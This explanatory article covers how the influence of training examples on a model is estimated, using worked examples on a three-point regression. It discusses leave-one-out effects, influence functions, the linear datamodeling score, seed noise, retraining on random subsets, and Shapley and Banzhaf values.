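# Estimating the effect of training data on a model: why influence estimators approximate, and how they trade accuracy, assumptions and cost

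## What training data influence is and how estimates of it are checked

Training data influence is the change that one or more training examples cause in a trained model's behaviour. A training example is one item in the data a model learns from, such as a labelled photograph, a patient record or a document. Researchers measure influence to trace a model's output back to the data behind it, for instance to find the mislabelled examples that caused a wrong prediction. Much of the literature calls this subject data attribution.

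The direct way to measure the influence of a training example is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models. This usually takes too much compute, so most work uses influence estimators, which approximate the result with fewer retrainings or none.

### Parameters, loss and data weights

A model computes outputs from inputs using a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. The loss L(z; θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on an item z. Training adjusts θ to make the total loss over the training examples small.

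For neural networks the search is usually some form of gradient descent. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. A training run starts from initial parameters θ₀ and repeatedly takes a small step against the gradient:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here the learning rate η sets the step size. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, taken in random order, and the initial parameters are also random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so two runs on the same data with different seeds generally end at different parameters.

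The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss and describes the loss's curvature. In a direction of high curvature, even a small move away from the minimum raises the loss a lot, so the other examples limit how far a single example can shift the parameters, but in a flat direction it can shift them a long way.

A data set of three points illustrates all of this. Suppose we fit the line y = θx to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6) by least squares, so that the loss on each point is (θx − y)². The total loss is 14θ² − 46θ + 41, its gradient is 28θ − 46, and its Hessian is the single number 28. Gradient descent from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.01 moves to 0.46, then to 0.79, and converges to θ = 23/14, or about 1.643, where the gradient is zero.

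Now multiply each example's loss by a data weight wᵢ, where 1 keeps the example and 0 removes it. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, use such weights to write the whole of training as a function: weights go in, a trained model comes out, and a measurement on that model gives one number. That number is the query, the model output whose dependence on the data is under study, and it is usually the loss on one test item. For the three points the first half of the function has an exact formula:

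θ(w) = (w₁ + 4w₂ + 18w₃) / (w₁ + 4w₂ + 9w₃)

Removing an example changes its weight from 1 to 0. An influence function is the derivative of the query with respect to the example weights, and it instead describes the effect of an infinitesimal change. A deep network has no formula like the one above, so finding its output at new example weights generally requires retraining it.

### The leave-one-out effect

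The oldest and simplest measure of influence compares the query's loss with and without one example. Write θ for the parameters after training on everything, and θ₋ᵢ for the parameters after training on everything except example i. The leave-one-out effect of example i on a query q is

L(q; θ₋ᵢ) − L(q; θ)

A positive value means that removing the example raises the loss, so the example helped. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), a survey of the field, uses this sign and calls helpful examples proponents and harmful ones opponents. The opposite sign is also common, because some authors differentiate the loss with respect to the example's weight, and adding weight to a helpful example lowers the loss.

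Refitting the line gives the exact effect of each of the three points. The last two columns use two test items as queries, both at x = 4, with true values 4 and 8. When the line is fitted to all three points, the losses on these items are 6.61 and 2.04.

| Removed | Refitted θ | Change in θ | Effect on loss at (4, 4) | Effect on loss at (4, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.692 | +0.049 | +1.06 | −0.53 |
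| (2, 2) | 1.900 | +0.257 | +6.35 | −1.88 |
| (3, 6) | 1.000 | −0.643 | −6.61 | +13.96 |
| (2, 2) and (3, 6) | 1.000 | −0.643 | −6.61 | +13.96 |
| (1, 1) and (2, 2) | 2.000 | +0.357 | +9.39 | −2.04 |

The point (3, 6) harms the first query and helps the second, so whether an example is helpful depends on the query.

The influence of a group is the effect of removing all its members at once, which can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Removing (2, 2) and (3, 6) one at a time changes θ by +0.257 and −0.643, which add up to −0.386. Removing them together changes it by −0.643, because without (3, 6) the two remaining points both lie exactly on y = x, and removing one of them has no further effect. For (1, 1) and (2, 2), the separate changes add up to +0.307 but the joint change is +0.357, because when only one point is removed, the other partly makes up for its loss. Hammoudeh and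 Lowd report this as the typical pattern for groups of related examples, whose joint influence is often larger than the sum of their separate influences.

Some uses need the numerical value of an effect, while others need only a ranking. For the query (4, 4), the order from most helpful to most harmful is (2, 2), (1, 1), (3, 6). That order is enough for someone who wants to inspect the worst examples by hand, but predicting the loss after retraining requires the values. An estimator that returned every effect at a tenth of its true size would rank the examples perfectly and still be useless for predicting the loss.

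### From case deletion to neural networks

Statisticians studied these effects in linear regression long before anyone applied them to neural networks. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed to judge each data point by how far the fitted coefficients move when the point is absent, a procedure later known as case deletion. On the face of it this takes n + 1 regressions for n points. Cook used an algebraic identity to get every deletion exactly from the single fit to the full data. For a line through the origin the result reduces to

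change in θ = −xᵢeᵢ / [(1 − hᵢ) Σx²], with hᵢ = xᵢ² / Σx²

where eᵢ is the residual, the gap between the observed and the fitted value. The point (3, 6) has a residual of 1.071 and an h of 9/14, and the formula gives −0.643, the same as refitting.

The formula also shows that the worst-fitting point need not be the most influential. Of the three points, (2, 2) fits worst, with a residual of −1.286, yet (3, 6) moves the line more than twice as far because it lies further from the origin. Cook found the same thing in a well-known set of American employment figures for 1947 to 1962. The year 1956 had the largest residual after allowing for its standard error, but deleting 1951 moved the estimates most.

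*The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) treats a statistical estimate as a function of the whole data distribution and studies essentially its first derivative to see how sensitive the estimate is to small disturbances. Derivatives are available for a much wider range of models than Cook's identity, which depends on the algebra of least squares. However, a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change in a data point's weight, while the question is usually about removing the point completely.

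Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought influence functions to modern machine learning. Most earlier statistical work used very small data sets; they mention a 1980 example with 24 data points and 10 parameters. They computed influence functions for a classifier with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images, using only the gradients and the Hessian at the end of training. They also tried the method on neural networks, where its mathematical assumptions fail, so they had to check the estimates by experiment.

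### Checking single removals

Koh and Liang's test was to carry out some of the retrainings and compare. On MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, they chose a test image that the model got wrong, took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, and retrained without each one in turn. For logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters they repeated the test on 100 images and found a Pearson correlation of 0.86. (A Pearson correlation is 1 when two sets of numbers lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.)

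The network result is encouraging, but the test was easy. It covered only the examples with the largest estimated influence, whose effects are probably easiest to detect. Each retraining also started from the already trained parameters and ran for 30,000 more steps, so the new model had less chance to diverge from the original than if it had been trained from scratch.

*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that when a data set is large, a model retrained without one example is often indistinguishable from the original, even after averaging over several seeds. Even a good influence estimate can then correlate poorly with the results of leave-one-out retraining, because those results are mostly noise.

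### The linear datamodeling score

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed a test that removes many examples at once, so that the effects are large enough to see. This test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), has since become the standard check. After an estimator has scored every training example for a given query, the test goes as follows.

1. Draw m random subsets of the training data, all of the same size. Half of the data is a common choice.
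2. Train a model on each subset and record the query's value. To reduce noise, train several models per subset with different seeds and average them.
3. Predict the query's value for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the m predictions and the m actual values. This replaces each number by its rank and correlates the ranks.
5. Repeat for many queries, using the same retrained models, and average.

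A score of 1 means that, for every query, the estimator ranked the subsets in the same order as retraining did. A score of 0 means that its rankings were no better than random on average, and a negative score means that they tended to be reversed. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough for a stable result, regardless of the number of training examples. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) used 100 subsets for image classifiers and 64 for diffusion models, which generate images.

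The three points give a small example of the LDS. The scores are the exact leave-one-out effects on the query (4, 4), which are 1.06 for (1, 1), 6.35 for (2, 2) and −6.61 for (3, 6). A positive score means that the point lowers the loss, so the predicted loss for a subset is minus the sum of its scores. Without (3, 6), the predicted loss is −7.40 and the actual loss is 0. Without (1, 1), they are 0.26 and 7.67, and without (2, 2), they are 5.56 and 12.96. Every prediction is too low by 7.40, but the order is right, so the LDS is 1.

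When each subset contains a single point, the LDS falls to 0.87, although the scores are still the exact effects of single removals. A model fitted to (1, 1) alone and a model fitted to (2, 2) alone are identical, with a loss of 0, but the summed scores rank one below the other. How well an estimator does therefore depends partly on how much data the test removes.

The drop comes from step 3, which assumes that the effect of a group is the sum of its members' effects. Park and colleagues chose the sum because nearly all existing methods already assume it, openly or implicitly. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that two models can respond quite differently to combinations of examples and still have the same individual scores, so a test of those scores cannot distinguish them. The use of ranks is a second limitation because, as Deng and colleagues note,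 an estimator can have a high LDS while its values are wrong by a large factor.

Random variation between training runs also affects the score, and it does so in a predictable direction. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that noise in the retrained values pulls the LDS towards zero. For the version of the score that uses Pearson correlation, the relation is

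measured score = noise-free score / √(1 + λ/R)

where R is the number of seeds per subset and λ is the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. For ResNet-9, a small image classifier, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, they put λ at 3.43 for the median query. Put into the formula, that figure gives a flawless estimator a score of only about 0.48 with one seed per subset and 0.77 with five. For the language model GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text λ was 0.39, and the same flawless estimator would reach 0.96 with five seeds. So a raw score of 0.5 could be close to the ceiling in one experiment and mediocre in another, and comparing LDS figures across papers is risky unless the models, subset sizes and numbers of seeds agree.

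Vary and colleagues correct for this by estimating the noise from as few as two seeds per subset and subtracting its contribution. This reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer retrainings. The reduction matters because the check can require training thousands of models. Their reference results for CIFAR-10 used 300 subsets with 40 seeds each, or 12,000 models.

### What an estimator trades

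A high LDS would be easy to get with unlimited computing power. Park and colleagues describe retraining on many random subsets of the data and fitting the scores directly to the results. This works well but may require training tens or even hundreds of thousands of models. Any method that uses less computation has to give something up, so estimators trade off three things: how closely they match the result of retraining, how little they assume about the model and its training, and how much computation they need.

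Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey shows that the main families of estimators make different trade-offs. Methods based on retraining work for any kind of model and assume almost nothing about it, but they require the compute to retrain it. Classical influence functions need only one trained model, but they assume that the loss is smooth and convex (shaped like a single bowl) and that training has reached its minimum. Deep networks do not have convex losses. Methods that follow the training run need neither assumption, but they require parameters saved during training and a formula that fits the particular optimizer.

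## Why the exact effect is rarely computed

Measuring one leave-one-out effect takes two training runs, one with the example and one without it. Measuring the effect of every example in a data set this way is much harder, because it takes a separate retraining for each one. Two models trained on the same data also differ from each other, which makes the effect of removing an example hard to isolate. For many purposes, the exact effects would add little to a rough ranking.

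### Counting the retrainings

Computing the leave-one-out effects of n examples takes n + 1 training runs, one on all the data and one without each example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Suppose a small classifier trains on them in 3 to 5 minutes on one GPU. The 50,000 retrainings would then take roughly 100 to 170 GPU-days. The runs are independent, so a laboratory with 100 GPUs could finish in one or two days.

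Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that someone who keeps all n + 1 models can measure effects on a new query just by evaluating each model on it. But storing the models takes a lot of space. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and occupies about half a gigabyte at four bytes per parameter. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on an influence estimator that saves storage, uses a corpus of 232,585 blocks of Wikipedia text. Storing one copy of GPT-2 small for each omitted block would take about 115 terabytes. For the largest models, the plan fails before storage matters, because few organisations can pay for even one training run.

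Computing the exact effects of groups takes far more time. A data set of n examples has 2ⁿ subsets, and each could produce a different model. For CIFAR-10, that number has more than 15,000 digits. There are about 1.25 billion pairs alone, and at 3 to 5 minutes each, they would take roughly 7,000 to 12,000 GPU-years. Adding up single effects can't replace these computations, because the joint effect of two examples can differ from the sum, as it did for the three-point line.

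### What the hardness theorem proves

Hammoudeh and Lowd also make the stronger claim that finding the exact effect of a single example on a multilayer network can be NP-complete in the worst case. Solutions to NP-complete problems can be checked quickly, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds them quickly in every case. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

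The claim rests on a theorem about fitting a network to data. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest (1988) studied a network with three nodes in two layers and any number of inputs. Each node outputs one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights and thresholds make the network reproduce every example in a given training set.

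They left open what happens when the nodes are smooth functions such as sigmoids. Later work on other kinds of node found the problem at least as hard. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) catalogues problems that are as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. One is deciding whether a network's error can go below a given threshold, even for fully connected networks with two inputs, two outputs and the common ReLU activation function. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) adds that, on a widely believed assumption, such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. It also observes that networks used in practice usually have designs that make training easier.

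All these results concern the best weights that exist, so they would apply to influence if training always found those weights. Let m(S) be the smallest number of mistakes that the three-node network can make on a set S of examples. For the empty set, m is 0. As examples are added one at a time, each raises m by 0 or 1, and that rise is the example's leave-one-out effect on the smallest possible number of mistakes. The rises sum to m for the full data, which is 0 exactly when perfect weights exist. A fast method for computing these effects would therefore also answer Blum and Rivest's question quickly.

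In practice, gradient descent takes a fixed number of steps from a given starting point and then stops, with no guarantee of finding the best weights. Once the seed is fixed, a leave-one-out effect is the difference between the results of two such runs, so computing it takes about twice as long as training once. Computing all n effects takes n + 1 times as long as training once, which is still polynomial. Later in their survey, Hammoudeh and Lowd also describe the leave-one-out effect as one of the few influence measures that can be computed in polynomial time when training is deterministic. People avoid retraining because even a polynomial-time computation can require too much compute, such as 100 GPU-days, and not because of the theorem.

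### Models with an exact shortcut

For some simple models, the structure of the model gives the result of retraining without the retraining.

Cook's identity for linear regression is the oldest case. The formula for a line through the origin extends to any number of parameters, and the derivation is short. Write A for the sum of xⱼxⱼᵀ over all examples, so that the least-squares parameters satisfy Aθ = Σxⱼyⱼ. Let δ be the change in θ when example i is removed. The new parameters satisfy the same equation without that example:

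(A − xᵢxᵢᵀ)(θ + δ) = Σxⱼyⱼ − xᵢyᵢ

Subtracting the original equation, and writing eᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ for the residual, gives

Aδ = −xᵢ(eᵢ − xᵢᵀδ)

The unknown δ is on both sides, but on the right it enters only through the single number xᵢᵀδ. Multiplying both sides by xᵢᵀA⁻¹ gives an equation for that number, with the solution xᵢᵀδ = −hᵢeᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ = xᵢᵀA⁻¹xᵢ. Putting this back in gives

δ = −A⁻¹xᵢeᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

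The leverage of the example, hᵢ, is how far the fitted value at xᵢ moves when yᵢ moves by one unit. With d parameters, building A takes about nd² operations, inverting it takes about d³, and each deletion then takes about d². For 50,000 examples and 100 parameters, all the deletions together take about as much computation as one further fit, whereas plain retraining would take 50,000 fits.

A nearest-neighbour classifier is even simpler, because it has no parameters to fit. It stores the training examples and labels a new item by a vote among the k closest. Removing an example outside those k changes nothing, while removing one of the k replaces it with the next closest. If the query is the share of votes for the correct label, it falls by 1/k when the removed example had the correct label and its replacement does not, rises by 1/k in the opposite case, and otherwise stays the same. Hammoudeh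 and Lowd describe how Jia and colleagues applied this to neural networks. Jia and colleagues computed features for every item with a pretrained network, built a nearest-neighbour classifier on those features, and calculated its effects exactly in time proportional to n log n. The effects are exact only for the nearest-neighbour classifier, but Jia and colleagues found that they ranked examples much as retraining did.

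*Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues, 2018) describes a shortcut for models that add up the outputs of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree has a structure, which is the set of tests that sort examples into leaves, and a number in each leaf. The shortcut, LeafRefit, assumes that removing a training example leaves every tree's structure unchanged, so it recalculates only the numbers. With squared error, a leaf holding examples with remaining errors of 1, 2 and 6 outputs their mean, 3. Without the last example, it outputs 1.5. This changes the predictions for the other examples in the leaf, and therefore the errors that later trees must correct, so LeafRefit recalculates the numbers in those trees too.

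Doing this for every example takes time proportional to the number of trees times n². Faster versions follow the knock-on changes only in the leaves where they are largest, and the fastest, SinglePoint, ignores them. Sharchilev and colleagues tested all of these on Adult, a standard data set, by comparing each version's ranking of training examples with the ranking from actual retraining. They did this separately for examples whose removal changes some tree's structure and for the rest. They measured agreement with NDCG, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly.

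| Version | Structure stays the same | Structure changes |
|---|---|---|
| SinglePoint | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 8 leaves per tree | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| 22 leaves per tree | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| LeafRefit | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Extra computation improves the results greatly in the middle column but not at all in the last one, where the fixed-structure assumption is false. Sharchilev and colleagues also built a version that estimates the derivative of the loss with respect to an example's data weight. An infinitesimal change in weight doesn't alter the structure, so the assumption always holds, and this version scored 1.00 in both groups. That score measures agreement with the exact derivative, but it doesn't show that the derivative predicts the effect of removing the example when the removal changes a tree's structure.

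### Noise from the seed

Even with unlimited computing power, the leave-one-out effect would be hard to measure for a neural network, because it varies with the random seed. For many image classifiers, the seed also determines how training images are randomly flipped and shifted. A model retrained without an example and with a new seed differs from the original for both reasons, and a single retraining cannot show how much each contributed.

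This also limits how well any estimator can do. For a given training set, let f be the query's value after training, which varies with the seed. Let F be its average over seeds, and let f̂ be an estimator's prediction. The error of the prediction splits into two parts:

f̂ − f = (f̂ − F) + (F − f)

Now square both sides and average over seeds. The first part is a constant and the second averages to zero, so their product also averages to zero. This leaves

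E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − F)² + E[(f − F)²]

Ilyas and Engstrom call the first term the reducible error and the second the irreducible error. A better estimator shrinks the reducible error, but no choice of f̂ affects the irreducible error, which is the variance of the query between seeds. Suppose the loss on a test item averages 2.00 across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.10, and an estimator predicts 2.05. The expected squared error is 0.0025 + 0.0100 = 0.0125, and a perfect estimator would reduce it only to 0.0100.

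The remedy is to measure F itself by averaging many runs. If single runs have standard deviation s, the average of R runs has a standard error of s/√R. Reaching a precision of σ therefore takes s²/σ² runs, and halving the error takes four times as many runs. Hammoudeh and Lowd accordingly say that the number of runs needed is on the order of 1/σ² for one example and n/σ² for the whole data set.

The ratio λ of seed variance to subset variance, which Vary and colleagues measured on random halves of the data, allows a rough estimate of how many runs that is. Assume that effects simply add up, and let τ be the standard deviation of the single effects. Each example has an even chance of being in a given half, so the choice of half produces a variance of about nτ²/4. The seed variance is then λnτ²/4, and the number of runs that brings the standard error down to τ is

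R = λn/4

For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, with λ = 3.43 and n = 50,000, this comes to about 43,000 runs per example. Vary and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on 50,000 examples from the question-answering data set QNLI, where λ = 0.19 gives about 2,400 runs. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on 4,656 blocks of text, λ = 0.39 gives about 450 runs. The two language models start every run from the same pretrained parameters, which is probably why the seed affects their results less.

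At 43,000 runs per example, the compute needed for CIFAR-10 rises from at least 100 GPU-days to at least 12,000 GPU-years. Each measured effect would still have an error as large as a typical effect. Removing many examples in each run is much more efficient, because every run then provides information about all of them. Averaging over random subsets takes advantage of this.

Averaging over enough runs can still reveal the effect of removing a single example. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on a data set about the strength of concrete. They removed single examples and compared the retrained networks with predictions obtained by differentiating through the training run. The correlation was close to 0 for individual runs, but when they averaged both the predictions and the retrained results over seeds, it rose steadily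 with the number of seeds and approached 90% with hundreds of them. They conclude that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy", and that some earlier reports of estimators failing the test may reflect too few seeds. This seems right for their network, but their estimator was unusually accurate and needed a lot of compute, so the result is weaker evidence about less compute-intensive methods on larger models.

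Training the models with and without the example from the same seed can reduce the number of runs needed, because much of the random variation is common to both and cancels in the difference. The variance of that difference is 2s²(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the paired runs, so pairing saves many runs when r is close to 1. *LoRIF* describes such an experiment with GPT-2 small and 1,024 training sequences. Both runs in each pair started from the same parameters and used the same batches, except that one run had seven sequences instead of eight in one batch. Measuring the effects of just 50 sequences over 50 seeds took 2,550 runs. Two estimators based on compressed gradients then reached average rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.40 with the measured effects. These correlations are modest, but the test was fairer than Koh and Liang's because the 50 sequences were chosen at random,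 not for having the largest estimated influence.

### One run or the average run

Averaging over seeds estimates how leaving out an example would change, on average, the models that a training procedure produces. But someone investigating a wrong answer from a model already in use wants to know how the example affected that particular model.

Ilyas and Engstrom treat this as a separate problem, which they call single-model data attribution. They fix the seed, which makes training a deterministic function of the data weights. The irreducible error is then zero, so an estimator could in principle be exactly right. A single retraining gives the exact effect of one example, but measuring the effect of each of the n examples in a data set still takes n + 1 runs. One can also compute exact derivatives of one run.

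The average effect over training runs matters more than the effect on a single run to someone choosing data for a model that has not been trained yet. An effect in one run may be accidental and absent from most other runs on the same data. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of an attacker who plants harmful training examples and cannot know which seed the victim will use. Averaging single-run effects over many seeds gives the average effect, but the average does not determine the effect on any particular run.

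Answering the single-run question also requires deciding what stays the same when an example is removed. In the GPT-2 experiment, the omitted sequence left a gap in its batch. If later sequences had moved up to fill the gap, every later batch would have changed, and the two runs would have diverged much as if they had different seeds.

A training example can affect how much predictions vary between training runs, as well as their average. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point shifted the average prediction most, while removing a different one changed the spread between runs most. They then ranked random groups of examples twice, once by effect on the average and once by effect on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 8% for the concrete data and 11% for MNIST digits, about what two unrelated rankings would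 give. An estimator that predicts the average perfectly might therefore not help find the examples that make training unstable.

### When a ranking is enough

If a use needs only a ranking of the training examples, even a rough ranking may be enough. In a search for mislabelled examples, for instance, it doesn't matter if the correctly labelled ones are in the wrong order relative to each other.

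Sharchilev and colleagues tested this by flipping the labels of 4,000 training examples in each of two data sets and 3,500 in a third. They ranked the examples by estimated influence and measured how well the ranking separated the flipped ones from the others. Every version of their method, including SinglePoint, did nearly as well as the best detector in the comparison, although SinglePoint's ranking had agreed poorly with actual retraining even where the tree structure stayed the same. The best detector ranked examples by how strongly the model favoured the opposite label, without estimating influence.

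The versions differed on a harder task. Sharchilev and colleagues chose test items whose predictions the flipped labels had made worse, then removed the training examples that seemed most harmful to each one. All versions improved the chosen items by similar amounts, but on two of the three data sets the cruder versions made predictions on the rest of the test set worse. A rough ranking was enough to find bad labels, but fixing one prediction without harming others required a better ranking.

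A rough ranking also helps when choosing training data. If estimated and true effects follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the examples ranked highest by the estimates have, on average, r times the true effect of those a perfect ranking would choose, with effects measured relative to their average. With a correlation of 0.4, choosing by the estimates therefore achieves 40% of the possible gain, which may be well worth having if the estimates take little compute.

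Retraining results in *LoRIF* support this. For ten queries, the paper reports how GPT-2 small's perplexity on the query changed when the model was retrained without some of its 232,585 training blocks, chosen by their estimated influence on that query. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. Removing the most helpful 10% of blocks raised it by 7.9, while removing the most harmful 10% lowered it by 2.7. Part of each change comes from training for fewer steps on less data, but both removals shortened training equally, so the gap of 10.5 comes from which blocks were removed. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because there were only ten queries.

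The argument fails when someone needs to know the size of each effect. Suppose a company wants to share 100 dollars among the people who supplied its data, in proportion to how much each helped. In the three-point example, (1, 1) and (2, 2) helped the query (4, 4) by 1.06 and 6.35, so their owners would receive about 14 and 86 dollars. If the effects were estimated at 3 and 4, the order would be right, but the owners would receive about 43 and 57 dollars. If all the estimates were too small by the same factor, the shares would still be correct, but a company that paid a fixed price per unit of improvement would underpay everyone.

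Exact leave-one-out effects would not make such payments fair either. If two people supply identical records, removing either record changes little because the other remains, so both people would receive almost nothing, even if the model depends heavily on what the records contain. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain, avoids this by averaging an example's effect over subsets of every size. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, computing it exactly requires 2ⁿ trainings.

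Predicting the result of a deletion also takes more than a ranking. A hospital that has to delete some patients' records will want to know how much accuracy its model will lose, and perhaps whether the model will still be safe to use. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that estimates using one popular approximation of the Hessian often correlate well with the true changes but get their size wrong by a large factor. A ranking alone does not show which examples are harmful and which are helpful, so even the sign of the change can be uncertain.

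Seed noise returns here as well. Machine unlearning methods try to alter a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) finds that researchers often test these methods on a single trained model, repeating only the unlearning step, typically 3 to 10 times. With I trained models and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

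a/I + b/(IJ)

where a is the variance between trained models and b is the variance between unlearning runs on the same model. When I is 1, no number of unlearning runs reduces the first term. A test of this kind can give a precise answer for one model and still be a poor guide to how the method will do on the next.

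## Estimating influence by retraining on random subsets

When each training run leaves out a large random part of the data, every run helps estimate the influence of every example, because each example is either in that run's training set or absent from it. Estimators built on this idea use only the list of training examples for each run and the resulting query values, so they work with any model, but they require many training runs.

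### Comparing models with and without an example

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used a simple four-step version of this method to find test images that a classifier gets right only because of particular training images.

1. Draw K random subsets of the training data. Feldman and Zhang put 70% of the examples in each.
2. Train a model on each subset and record the query's value.
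3. For each example, average the query over the models trained with it, and separately over the models trained without it.
4. Subtract one average from the other.

If the query is a loss, the estimate is the average loss without the example minus the average loss with it, so a positive value means the example helped. Feldman and Zhang's query was whether the model classified an image correctly, so they subtracted in the opposite order.

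With 4,000 models, each example is in about 2,800 training sets and missing from about 1,200. The same models can be used for every example, because only the sorting of results in step 3 changes. The rest of the training data also differs between the two groups of models, but at random, so its effect averages out as K grows.

For a query between 0 and 1, Feldman and Zhang proved that the expected squared error is at most

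1/(pK) + 1/((1 − p)K) + e^(−pK/16)/2

where p is the share of the data included or the share left out, whichever is smaller. The number of training examples does not appear in the bound. With p = 0.3 and the 4,000 models they trained for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the bound is 0.0012, which corresponds to an error of about 0.035. As with averaging over seeds, halving the error takes four times as many models.

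That is accurate enough to find strong effects. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a training image raised the chance of classifying a test image correctly by at least 0.15. On CIFAR-100, they found 1,095 such pairs using one set of 2,000 models and 1,062 using a separate set of 2,000, and about 82% of the pairs in each list were also in the other. Using all 4,000 models, they found 1,015 pairs. When they retrained without the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the paired test images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for almost all of the drop in accuracy on the test set.

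Most effects are much smaller. A rough idea of how many models they require comes from the earlier estimate for seed noise, where τ is the standard deviation of the single effects and λ is the ratio of seed variance to subset variance. With random halves of n examples, the query has a variance of (1 + λ)nτ²/4 across models. The difference between two averages of K/2 models each has 4/K times that variance, so its standard error falls to τ when

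K = n(1 + λ)

For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, this means training about 220,000 models, which takes 460 to 770 GPU-days at 3 to 5 minutes per model. Removing images one at a time would take 43,000 runs for each image.

### How the subset size changes the answer

Feldman and Zhang's method estimates an example's effect within a random 70% of the data, which can differ greatly from its effect within the full data. Suppose two training examples are identical. The query's loss is 1 if the model has trained on at least one of them and 3 if it has trained on neither, and no other example affects the loss. Removing one copy from the full data doesn't change the loss, so each copy's leave-one-out effect is zero.

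In a random subset, a copy lowers the loss by 2 only when the other copy is absent. With 70% subsets, the other copy is absent about 30% of the time, so the method gives each copy an influence of 0.6. With 50% subsets it gives each copy 1.0, and with 95% subsets only 0.1.

Larger subsets bring the estimate closer to the leave-one-out effect, but fewer models are trained without any given example. By Feldman and Zhang's bound, subsets containing 95% of the training data require about 4.4 times as many models as 70% subsets for an equally accurate estimate. They chose 70% as a rough compromise.

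### The Shapley value

The Shapley value avoids choosing one subset size by averaging over all of them. Let the utility U(S) be the amount by which training on the set S lowers the query's loss, compared with no training data at all. The Shapley value of example i in a data set D of n examples is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ [ 1/C(n−1, k−1) ] Σ_S [ U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S) ]

Here k runs from 1 to n, S runs over all sets of k − 1 other examples, and C(n−1, k−1) is the number of such sets. For each k, the formula averages the gain from adding example i to each set S. It then averages these n results, so every set size counts equally.

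The table shows the whole calculation for the three-point line, where the query is again the loss at (4, 4). With no data, the line stays at θ = 0, the same starting point as before, and the loss is 16. The middle columns show the average fall in loss when a point is added to none, one or both of the others.

| Point | Joins none | Joins one | Joins both | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 16.00 | 1.52 | 1.06 | 6.19 |
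| (2, 2) | 16.00 | 4.17 | 6.35 | 8.84 |
| (3, 6) | 0.00 | −10.31 | −6.61 | −5.64 |

The "joins both" column contains the leave-one-out effects. The Shapley values add up to 9.39, the total fall in loss from 16 to 6.61. Most of the Shapley value of (1, 1) comes from the case where it is the only training point. That case is of little use to someone deciding whether to delete the point from the full data set.

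The argument for the Shapley value is usually about fairness. Deng and colleagues list four conditions that only this rule satisfies together:

- **Null player:** an example that never changes the utility gets zero.
- **Symmetry:** two examples that contribute equally to every subset get the same value.
- **Additivity:** if the utility is a sum of two utilities, each example's value is the sum of its values under the two.
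- **Efficiency:** the values of all the examples add up to the utility of the full data set.

For the two identical examples, symmetry requires equal values and efficiency requires them to add up to 2, so each gets 1. With ten copies, each would get 0.2. Leave-one-out effects violate efficiency here because they add up to zero, even though the copies together lower the loss by 2.

According to Deng and colleagues, Kwon and Zou question whether efficiency matters for machine learning, because a ranking is often enough and model performance is rarely tied directly to money that someone must divide. Without the efficiency condition, subset sizes can be weighted differently. The Banzhaf value, for example, gives every subset the same weight. Almost all subsets of a large data set contain about half of it, so retraining on random halves estimates something close to the Banzhaf value.

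Feldman and Zhang instead connect influence estimated from random halves with the Shapley value, but the two can differ greatly. If an example has ten identical copies, retraining on random halves gives each copy an influence of only about 0.004, because at least one of the other nine is almost always present. The Shapley value of each copy is higher because it gives equal weight to each subset size, including small sizes at which the other copies are likely to be absent.

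### Sampling the Shapley value

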